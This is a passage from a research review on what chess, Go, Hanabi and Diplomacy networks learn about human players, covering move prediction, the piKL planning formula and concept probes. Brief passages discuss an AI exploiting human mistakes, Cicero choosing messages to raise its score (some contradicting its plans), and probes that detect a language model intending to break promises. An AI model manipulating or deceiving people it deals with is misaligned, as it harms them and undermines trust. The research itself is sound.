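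Some of what the network learned here applies to programs as well as people. A program that searches also plays worse with less time, so knowing that players get worse under time pressure counts as general agent modelling. Knowing how much worse people get, and in which positions they make their extra mistakes, would be specific to humans.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used ratings and clock times to predict blunders directly. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, a network that saw only the board was right 67.7% of the time. Adding ratings, clock times and similar information raised this to 71.7%. The added information included Stockfish's evaluation of the position, so some of the gain may come from a better assessment of the position. The researchers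 also tried to predict blunders with the Maia networks, but networks built for the task did far better.

### Earlier positions

The best move in a chess position depends only on where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and a few facts about castling, *en passant* captures, repetition and the move count. If earlier positions also help a network predict people's moves, they may therefore contain information about the players.

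Monroe and colleagues tested whether earlier positions help predict human moves, using the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3. The model matched 54.0% of moves with no earlier positions and 55.4% with either seven or 31. The gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. They suggest that earlier moves provide information about the player, which helps most at low ratings because weak players are the least consistent.

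A simpler explanation is that the network needs earlier positions to infer which moves are legal. Maia-3 has to infer castling rights and the availability of *en passant*, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. One earlier position is enough to show whether an *en passant* capture is possible, and seven can also show whether a king has recently moved and lost the right to castle. Some of the 1.4 points must come from this, but probably not many, because these facts matter in only a small share of positions.

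The Otter network (Kumar S, 2026) receives castling rights and *en passant* squares directly, yet adding the last 20 moves still raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9%. Missing information about these rules therefore cannot explain most of the gain. But Otter is a weak predictor without history. Maia-2, which also sees only the current position, scored 53.3% in its own tests. The list of moves may have compensated for Otter's poor processing of the position, in which case the gain would overstate what history reveals about people.

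Giving the original Maia the last 12 half-moves as input raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Zhang et al. and Monroe et al. both describe Maia as a network that doesn't use past moves, which conflicts with the original paper. If Zhang et al. gave Maia only the current position, the 51.6% in the table may be too low.

Earlier positions could also reduce the computation the network needs. The opponent's last move often creates a new threat, which is easier to find if the input shows which piece just moved. This would help any network with limited computation, whether it predicts human moves or looks for the best move. If this were the main reason history helps, it should help most with strong players, where a larger network also helps most, but Monroe and colleagues found the reverse.

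For Maia-3, 31 earlier positions were no more useful than seven. Kumar S found something similar by hiding older moves from the finished Otter network. With clock information included, it scored 54.0% with the last five moves, 55.0% with ten and 55.2% with twenty. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from the last few moves. This fits short-term effects better than a gradually improving picture of the player, since evidence about a player's character or true strength should build up over a game.

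Some short-term effects have little to do with human psychology. A player who has moved a knight halfway to a good square will probably move it the rest of the way, and so would many programs. Others seem more human. A player who did not respond to an attack on a rook last turn probably did not notice it and may miss it again. People may also look mainly at the part of the board where the last move was played. The current position alone does not show which threats are new and which the player has already overlooked.

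Leela's output, by contrast, usually depended little on the earlier positions in a game, though in some cases the history changed it a great deal for unclear reasons. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues wanted to change individual positions without inventing a history for each one, so they fine-tuned Leela (trained it a little further) to give the same output with or without history. The new version solved puzzles as well as the original and was equally strong in games against it.

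History therefore seems unnecessary for strong play but useful for predicting people. The comparison is inexact because playing strength and prediction accuracy measure different things. Without history, Leela could choose different moves of equal quality and remain just as strong. A closer test would be to train one architecture to predict a program's moves, with and without history, and then do the same for human moves. Every network would receive castling rights and the other rule information directly. If history helped only with the human moves, the case for human-specific knowledge would be much stronger.

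Another test would use transpositions, different orders of moves that reach the same position. Researchers could find human games that reached a position by different routes but with the same last move. If the players then chose different moves, and the network predicted the differences, neither the rules nor the latest threat could explain its success.

### Thinking time and resignation

Chess players also decide how long to think and when to resign. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie to predict both. Allie is a 355-million-parameter transformer that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. They trained it on 91 million blitz games from Lichess. For each position, it predicts the next move, how many seconds the player will take and who will win. Resignation is one of the moves it can predict.

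Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.697, accounting for about half of the variation. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of the others.

A self-play network isn't trained on human thinking times. AlphaZero used the same number of simulations for every move, so its games don't show which positions take longer to decide. But much of human thinking time depends on the position, since people take longer when several moves look good than when only one is reasonable. How evenly Leela's policy spreads probability over the moves could probably predict some of this variation.

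The clock also explains a large part of how long players think. Dziwniel and Lu found that giving their network clock information reduced its average error in predicting thinking time from 3.45 to 2.33 seconds. In severe time trouble, players took 1.2 seconds on average. The network with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1.

Resignation may be even simpler to model, since people usually resign when they are losing badly. A rule that resigns whenever Leela's value output falls below some threshold might do almost as well as Allie. Zhang and colleagues had no baseline for comparison because they knew of no earlier engine that modelled resignation. Until someone tests such a rule, Allie's success is weak evidence that it has learned when people give up hope, rather than just which positions are lost.

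Allie can also use its predicted thinking times to play better. One version searches longer where it expects a person to think longer, averaging 50 simulations per move. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136. With 50 simulations on every move it reached 2318, and with the variable number it reached 2528. Extra calculation therefore seems to help a program in the same positions where people stop to think, which is further evidence that thinking time depends partly on the position.

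These results also show that models with similar move-matching accuracy can differ greatly in playing strength. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, although the two versions were almost 400 rating points apart against strong opponents. Search barely changed Allie's overall accuracy, whereas it caused a large drop in Maia's. It did improve Allie's predictions of players rated above 2300. These players calculate a great deal, so a good model of them may need some calculation too.

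### Individual players

Two players with the same rating may have very different styles. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues adapted a method for recognising speakers by their voices to train a transformer that identifies players from their moves alone. The network represents players and their games as points in a space, and players with similar styles lie close together.

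Monroe and colleagues report that a few games are enough to identify a player reliably, and they also summarise later work on predicting individuals. Researchers improved predictions for particular players by training a network further on their games. Maia4All, a more recent method, needs far fewer games because it starts from prototype players and adjusts the representation to the new person.

Programs have playing styles too, so recognizing a player by their moves does not clearly require human-specific knowledge, although a player's identity does not change which move is best. Even the strongest Leela versions often choose different moves, so a similar method could probably tell them apart. Researchers could train the method on games between many self-play networks and compare the features it uses with those it uses for people. Features that separate people but not programs would be better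 candidates for human-specific knowledge.

A model can also recognise a player without understanding them. A player may always answer one opening the same way, or exchange queens at every opportunity. A list of such habits could identify the player and improve predictions without representing what the player wants or notices.

### A table of errors or a model of a player

Suppose again that a bishop attacks a queen from the far side of the board, and that three in ten players rated 1100 miss the threat and leave the queen where it is. One predictor could store that rate in a table, indexed by player rating and type of attack. Another could represent which threats the player has probably noticed, then predict what someone who had noticed only those would do. Both would give the mistake a probability of 0.3, so tests of move-matching accuracy or perplexity on such positions could not distinguish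 them.

Simple models can predict human moves well. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), Zhong, Huang and Greenberg built a separate n-gram model for each of seven skill groups. An n-gram model is very close to a lookup table, since it counts how often each move follows a given short sequence of moves. The method was up to 39.1% more accurate than their benchmark.

Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, used textbook advice about openings to predict moves. They wrote rules to track behaviours such as controlling the centre, developing pieces and castling, then trained simple classifiers on these features using only 5,000 games. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time about whether a person had played a given move. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this balanced yes-or-no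 task, so the figure is not comparable with Maia's accuracy in choosing among all legal moves. In a second task, the method did not match Maia at estimating how likely players were to choose each move.

Maia predicts moves well in the middle of the game, where nearly every position is new, so it must be doing more than looking up exact positions or sequences in a table. Its predictions don't rule out a table whose entries describe features such as "queen under attack from a distance", because such a table can also generalise to new positions.

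Experiments that change one input at a time have a similar limit. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock, the blunder rate fell, which showed that their network uses the clock in roughly the right way, but a table with a column for time remaining could do the same. Unusual combinations, such as a very strong player with two seconds left in a beginner's position, are a harder test because a table may have no suitable entry for them, though a larger table could still cover any particular set of tests.

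The difference between a table of people's errors and a model of what they notice may not matter much for one of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns, that a system could exploit people's mistakes. A good enough table would make this possible, at least in familiar situations. A model of what people notice would be more useful in situations that no table covers.

Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart. If it represents what a player has noticed, a single internal feature might stand for "the player has not seen the attack on the queen". That feature should be weaker for higher-rated players and stronger under time pressure. Removing it should change both the predicted move and the predicted thinking time. In a network that works more like a set of tables, researchers should be able to remove the part that predicts the mistake without changing the predicted thinking time.

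## Diplomacy: planning tied to human play

Unlike a chess program, which can find the best move without a model of people, a Diplomacy agent that has to win among people has a practical reason to learn about them, because its results depend heavily on the other six players.

### Why self-play is enough for two players but not for seven

In a zero-sum game, one side can gain only what others lose. If the game has two players, each can look for a minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In a balanced game, a player who follows this strategy will not lose on average against any opponent. With enough computation, suitable self-play algorithms approach such a strategy without any information about the opponent.

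The Diplomacy map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player wins outright by holding 18 supply centres. Each turn, every player orders each of their units to stay, move, carry an army across water or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, which can come from another player's unit. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

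Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. If three survivors hold 16, 9 and 9 centres, the leader scores about 61%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

The scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so it is zero-sum too, but two players can still gain together at the expense of a third. Suppose England and France want to force an enemy out of Belgium. England can attack with French support, or France can attack with English support. Either arrangement works if both players expect it, but if both attack, or both offer support, the attempt fails. Agents that train together will settle on one arrangement, but nothing in the rules ensures that people have settled on the same one.

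In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that even unlimited computation would not solve this problem. Their clearest example is that agents learning to communicate only by playing one another would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### DORA: Diplomacy without human data

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, the first agent to learn the seven-player game without any human data. Like AlphaZero, DORA improves its networks by searching during self-play, but its search has to handle simultaneous moves and often more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders per player.

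A policy network proposes about 50 combinations of orders for each player, and a value network scores the positions they could lead to. DORA then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It trains the policy network to match the equilibrium and the value network to predict the equilibrium's expected scores. To find good orders that the policy network doesn't propose, DORA also changes a few neighbouring orders in a promising combination and keeps the new version if it scores better.

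DORA played 26 games against leading human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. But DORA only approximates a minimax strategy, and an agent trained to beat it won about 90% of their games.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents in the seven-player game by playing one copy of an agent against six copies of another. DipNet is a network that imitates human players. SearchBot uses networks trained on human games and searches one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved its value network through self-play. Each row of the table shows the single agent's average score.

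| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separate runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below the 14.3% average among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot had almost no chance among DORAs. Each agent does well among copies of itself, which is consistent with the two following incompatible conventions.

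However, two DORA agents that differed only in their random seed did just as badly when they played with each other. Much of the difference between DORA and the human-like agents may therefore have little to do with people specifically, because any two groups that learn separately can develop different conventions.

This complicates the comparison of human-trained and self-play networks. Human conventions are human-specific knowledge, but a feature that encodes which of two allies usually attacks is very different from one that encodes what people overlook. Researchers could check whether a feature in the human-trained network also appears in many DORA runs. If it appears in only some of them, it probably reflects one of several workable conventions.

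DORA also predicts people poorly. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), it predicted 29.1% of human orders correctly, compared with 37.8% for the human-started agent. The best Leela versions match more than 40% of human chess moves, although the number of options is similar, at about 26 orders per Diplomacy unit and 30 moves per chess position. This comparison is rough, and weak play may explain part of DORA's low accuracy, since the seven-player version used a smaller network to save computation.

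### The piKL formula for one decision

Jacob and colleagues wanted an agent that was stronger than a human-imitation network but still played like a person. Their method, piKL, penalises a planner for departing from an anchor policy, which is a network trained to imitate people.

Suppose a player has to choose one action. Let Q(a) be the expected score of action a, and let τ(a) be the probability the anchor policy gives it. The planner chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

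Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. The derivative with respect to π(a) therefore has to equal the same constant, c, for every action:

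Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ = c

Solving for π(a) shows that it is proportional to

τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Dividing by the sum over all actions makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose people choose a familiar order 80% of the time and a better but less obvious one 20% of the time, so τ = (0.8, 0.2). The expected scores are Q = (0.4, 0.6). With λ = 1, the two weights are 0.8 × e^0.4 ≈ 1.19 and 0.2 × e^0.6 ≈ 0.36, which gives probabilities of about (0.77, 0.23), very close to the anchor. With λ = 0.1, the weights are about 43.7 and 80.7, and the probabilities become about (0.35, 0.65).

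At λ = 0.1, the new policy raises the expected score from 0.44 to 0.53, with a penalty of about 0.05. Always choosing the better order would raise the score to 0.6 but increase the penalty to 0.16. As λ approaches zero, the planner ignores the anchor and always takes the better order, and as λ grows very large, it imitates people.

The formula can also predict what a person will do, by treating them as someone who usually follows human habits but departs from them when enough is at stake.

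### Planning for seven players at once

In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on what the other players do, and their choices depend on everyone else's. Jacob and colleagues' program therefore works in rounds. It begins by taking up to 30 likely combinations of orders for each player from the anchor policy. In each round, it draws one combination for every player and calculates how each of a player's options would have scored against the others' choices. It keeps a running average of these scores, Q_t(a), and sets the next probabilities in proportion to

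exp((Q_t(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ_t + λ))

Here κ_t is a temperature that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. When κ_t is negligible, the expression reduces to the formula for one decision. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

With a single λ, the program treats every player as equally willing to depart from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution in DiL-piKL, where "DiL" stands for "distributional lambda". Each player draws a new λ in every round, which represents uncertainty about that player's type. If half the players in the earlier example had λ = 1 and half had λ = 0.1, the combined prediction would be about (0.56, 0.44). A mixture also keeps some probability on poor moves that a single low λ would almost rule out.

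The agent can use a different λ for itself. For most turns, Bakhtin and colleagues drew the players' λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability during planning, but chose the agent's own orders with λ = 0.0001. This let the agent plan for human-like opponents without having to imitate their mistakes.

### Accuracy and strength in four games

The Maia researchers found that tree search made their network worse at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues found that the effect depends on how strongly the search favours moves to which the network assigns high probability. A setting in AlphaZero-style search controls this preference and plays much the same role as λ. They tested several values of the setting at 50 simulations per move, using Maia for chess and a network trained on about 73,000 professional games for Go.

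They also tested piKL in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players give each other limited hints about which cards to play, so a good partner has to understand what the other player means by a hint. The imitation network learned from about 236,000 two-player games. In the table's last column, the chess and Go figures come from the weakest anchoring tested, and the Hanabi figure comes from search with no anchor penalty.

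| People whose moves the program predicts | Imitation alone | Best anchored search | Weak or no anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| Hanabi players | 63.6% | About the same | 25.3% |

In chess and Go, anchored search could predict human moves more accurately while winning more than 85% of games against the same network without search. The gain in chess accuracy was larger for stronger players, who probably calculate more. Calculating a move's consequences helps any player who wants to win, so this part of the prediction looks more like general agent modelling than human-specific knowledge.

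The large drop in Hanabi shows how far good play can depart from human play when players cooperate. At λ = 10, piKL kept the accuracy of the imitation network and raised the average score in games between two copies from 8.8 to 15.2 points out of 25. (The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores cover a wider range.)

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested predictions on 226 human games and measured strength against six copies of the imitation network. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people as well as the imitation network did and scored 21.1%. With weaker anchoring (λ = 0.001), it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for the same search without an anchor, and also predicted people better than that search did. The gain in strength is plausible because the opponents were themselves human imitators, so planning for human-like play gave better forecasts of their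 orders. In a more varied group of agents, the advantage in strength was small.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested an extension of piKL with real Hanabi players. The agent, piKL3, used different values of λ to model partners of different skill. In one experiment, 56 volunteers each played with a human expert, with piKL3 and with a simpler agent trained to be the best partner for an imitation network. They averaged 14.5 with the experts, 17.2 with piKL3 and 16.7 with the simpler agent. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error.

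In another experiment, expert players alternated between the two agents for a total of 224 games. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the simpler agent. The difference was suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.097). Both agents had learned from human data, so these experiments do not show how well a self-play agent would have done.

The 14 self-described experts among the volunteers averaged 23.1 points with the human experts and 19.3 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, while the training games came from a more mixed group of players. Learning how people play on average may therefore not prepare an agent well for the conventions of a particular group.

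### Diplodocus against human players

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used DiL-piKL in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Its training resembles DORA's, except that every search includes a penalty for departing from a fixed human-imitation policy. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, with higher and lower values of λ.

Four agents played in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human players, who ranged from beginners to experts. The agents were the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot. BRBot had learned to play as well as possible against six human imitators, with no penalty for playing unlike a person. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The Elo ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

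| Agent | Average score | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The differences between the top three agents could easily be due to chance, as could the lead over the best people. DORA's gap to the two Diplodocus agents is much harder to explain by chance. BRBot's result suggests that much of the benefit comes from training against human-like opponents, even if the agent itself is free to play differently.

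The tournament results are somewhat less certain because the contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But the two Diplodocus versions also did best in a separate test among many kinds of agents, scoring 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA.

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games by the four agents without knowing which was which. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

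Their comments on DORA are more consistent. All of them thought it played badly, and one wrote that it did not seem to account for "vindictiveness over always playing best". Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without allowing for how this would turn them against it. People may retaliate even when it hurts their own position. DORA had only played copies of itself, which may have been quicker to return to whatever moves served them best. These comments describe DORA's play, though, and its networks might still represent the likelihood of retaliation even if DORA doesn't use that information well.

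Self-play training can also make an agent play less like people. DNVI starts from human-trained networks and then learns by self-play without an anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues found that its orders moved further from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High stayed good at predicting people and became much stronger.

### Cicero: predicting people from what they write

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero to play the full game, including negotiation. It learned from 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included dialogue, totaling almost 13 million messages.

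Cicero's anchor policy takes the board and the conversation as input and predicts which orders people would give. An imitation network alone is unreliable for this because it can learn accidental links between messages and orders, so Cicero uses DiL-piKL to combine the prediction with an estimate of what each player stands to gain.

It does this separately for each opponent, using only the conversation it has had with that player. This matters when Cicero and an ally are planning an attack, because the victim has not seen their messages. Cicero then samples 1,000 combinations of orders for the other players and reweights them to allow for agreements it cannot see. Finally, it chooses the action a that maximises

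u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where u(a) is its expected score against the predicted orders and τ(a) is the probability of the action under the anchor policy. If people would choose one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, Cicero takes the rarer one whenever it is worth at least 0.0042 more. The anchor thus has much more influence on Cicero's predictions of other players than on its own choice.

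In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and moves its own forces away. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts a 90% chance that England will attack, and keeps its armies on the coast. If England accepts but asks France to abandon two valuable provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves its armies in place. During planning, Cicero relies on what people usually do after such messages and on whether breaking the promise would benefit the other player, rather than on a separate lie detector.

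The planned orders also guide what Cicero writes. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model produces messages that fit the orders Cicero plans to give and those it seeks from the recipient. Before sending a message, Cicero predicts how all the players would respond and rejects messages that would lower its expected score. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation applies quite directly, since Cicero uses its model of people to decide what to tell them. Its designers did aim for largely honest dialogue by basing the messages on its real plans.

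Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 without its opponents knowing it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some of its messages contradicted its plans. Cicero also modeled how dialogue would affect the current turn, but not how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

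*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper holds that mastery would require an agent to keep its messages consistent with its actions, discuss alliances as well as tactics, and use persuasion and deception. Cicero may therefore win more through strategy than through conversation, so its victories are weak evidence that it models other people in detail.

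### Taking the human part out

piKL keeps human imitation in a separate anchor policy, so researchers can run the same agent with and without it. This is much harder with Maia, where what the model learned about people is mixed with everything else in one network.

Some human influence remains even when λ is set to zero. In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent, the imitation network also supplied the list of possible orders, and the value network had learned from human games. Diplodocus's other networks learned through self-play with the anchor, so they have probably absorbed some human conventions too. Only an agent such as DORA, which never used an anchor or human games, allows a comparison free of human data.

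The anchor has also learned the rules and sound tactics, so replacing it would be more informative than removing it. One possible replacement is a policy that gives every order the same probability. piKL then predicts a player who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones and has no preference for human habits.

A better replacement would be a network trained to imitate DORA's games. It would learn the rules and sound tactics but not human conventions. Researchers could run both this network and the human anchor with the same search, list of possible orders and value network trained without human data, then measure how well each version predicts people. Any advantage of the human anchor would mostly come from what it had learned from human games.

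These networks would also suit a comparison of internal features. For their tests, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues retrained DORA, DNVI and a human-imitation agent with the same architecture as Diplodocus, so these agents don't differ in architecture, which is one of the main differences between Maia and Leela. DNVI is especially useful because it starts as a network trained on human play, so comparing its activations before and after self-play could show which features disappear as its play becomes less human.

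No published study appears to examine the activations of DORA, Diplodocus or Cicero. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses an earlier Diplomacy policy network and value function to explain agents' decisions, rather than to find out what the networks represent. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines language models that play Diplomacy, partly by having another model compare samples of their output. The results for the Diplomacy agents in this section are therefore all about behaviour. They show that human data changes how the agents play and how well they predict people, but they don't show how the networks store that information.

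*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) looked for related information inside a language model playing a simpler game of promises and betrayal. The researchers trained probes on activations from layer 32 of 48, taken when the model declared its intended action. The game sometimes changed this action at random, so they could compare cases with the same final action but different intentions. When the model promised to cooperate, its activations differed depending on whether it intended to keep its word. A classifier that used only the words of the model's private reasoning did no better than chance.

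A similar probe could test whether Cicero's anchor policy represents that another player is about to break a promise. Researchers would need to compare this probe with one given only the board and the messages, since an undefended province may be enough to predict a betrayal.

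## Probing both kinds of network for human concepts

Researchers have probed chess and Go networks much more than Diplomacy agents. Most probes look for ideas that players have names for, such as king safety in chess or, in Go, *atari* (a threat to capture stones on the next move). Many of these ideas turn up both in networks trained to imitate people and in self-play networks that never saw a human game. Researchers will probably have to probe for something else to find human-specific knowledge.

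### How a concept probe works

A researcher first needs a way to label positions. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player has two bishops, the number is 1 or 0. Other concepts, such as the difference between the two players' pawn counts, can take many values.

For a yes-or-no concept, McGrath and colleagues' probe takes the activations in one layer and calculates

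σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a probability that the concept is present. Suppose only two weights are nonzero, 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. If the matching activations are 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is about 0.82.

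Training the probe changes w and b but not the network. Each AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe that used all of them freely could fit its training labels by chance. McGrath and colleagues therefore add a penalty, λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|, to the probe's average squared error. The penalty grows with the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. A simple probe is also less likely to compute the concept itself rather than read it from the network.

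For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and score each probe as twice its accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0, 90% accuracy scores 0.8, and a perfect probe scores 1. For other concepts they use r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe explains.

A layer can't contain information about a position that wasn't in the input, so a probe's score only shows how easy the concept is to read at that layer. That is why the score means little without the controls on the raw input and on random labels.

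An untrained network is another control, because even random processing can make some properties easier to read. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on the text of chess games. Probes identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy in the trained network and 74.7% in an untrained copy. The untrained figure is probably this high in part because so many squares are empty.

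Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, added a control for the arrangement of the board. They studied an AlphaZero-type agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but left no meaningful Hex patterns. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on these boards from its accuracy on normal ones gives a better estimate of what the network has learned about Hex.

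Even with good controls, a probe may detect something that usually occurs together with the concept, and other methods can have the same problem. In a series of posts about Maia-3, researchers at first thought that one attention head, a unit that passes information between squares, detected knight forks. The final post, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, reports that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. A knight move that attacks two pieces is rarely pointless, so both descriptions fit many of the same positions.

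### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed all 20 layers of AlphaZero's main network at many points during a million training steps. They took some concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including mobility, threats and king safety. They programmed another 116, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. The test positions came from 100,000 human games, although AlphaZero had trained only on games against itself.

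Many of the concepts were easy to read from the trained network. By 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. The same probe did very badly early in training and began to improve only after about 16,000 steps. Many other concepts became easier to read at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero was also quickly adopting standard openings.

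AlphaZero came to rely on these concepts in an order a chess teacher would recognize. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from a few concepts at each stage of training. Material, the worth of the pieces on the board, became important first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000 steps onward. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess books.

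Before seeing any of these results, former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and noticed a similar progression. He found that the version from 32,000 steps was much better at evaluating material than the one from 16,000, and that the version from 64,000 was better at evaluating king safety. These results therefore seem to reflect real changes in how AlphaZero played.

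The best layer to probe depends on the concept. Probes get better at detecting whether a player can capture the queen over the first few layers. AlphaZero's filters only combine neighbouring squares, so information about a distant bishop takes several layers to reach the queen's square. Probe accuracy for threats of checkmate keeps rising throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero considers the opponent's possible moves as well as its own. This is at most general agent modelling, because the rules alone determine whether a checkmate is available.

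Other concepts become harder to read in later layers. The probe for the difference in piece counts is most accurate at an early layer and becomes much less accurate after that. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A low score can also come from the probe or the label. Some of the hardest concepts to read concerned pawns. There are usually more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe may need many weights to track them, and the penalty discourages this. When McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation, they found 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search deals with them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for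 them itself. The errors therefore came from a difference between the two programs, and AlphaZero's judgement was arguably more useful.

A second AlphaZero training run gave very similar results. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated the method on Leela networks with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero. It tested eight concepts, including checkmate threats and doubled pawns, and found similar patterns.

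In Hex, Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use the concepts. They chose nine patterns that Hex players recognise and, for those that help a player connect, built positions that the agent could win only by responding correctly. By the end of training, it could use all of these connecting patterns to win. The agent began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve, apparently because its search found the right moves first and the network then learned from the search.

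The exception was dead cells, spaces that cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. Even at the end of training, the agent wasted moves on dead cells in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes for this concept were less accurate. Training did little to discourage these moves, since a wasted move isn't penalized if the agent still wins.

### The same probes on two Go networks

Tomlin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They ran the same probes on their Go imitation network and on ELF OpenGo, the self-play network, using the same positions.

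Many Go terms are too vague for a program to check. *Influence*, for example, is the long-range effect of a player's stones, and strong players may disagree about how much a group has. Tomlin and colleagues therefore took their labels from written comments. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of lower-rated players until 2016, and used the 9,524 played on a full-size board. These games came with 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

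Each probe predicted from a position whether the reviewer's comment contained a particular word. Tomlin and colleagues chose the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and 60 control words, such as "the", "good" and "question". Half of the control words were the most frequent words overall, and the other half were about as frequent as the Go terms. If the probes predicted the control words just as well, their success with Go terms would be weak evidence that the networks had learned Go concepts.

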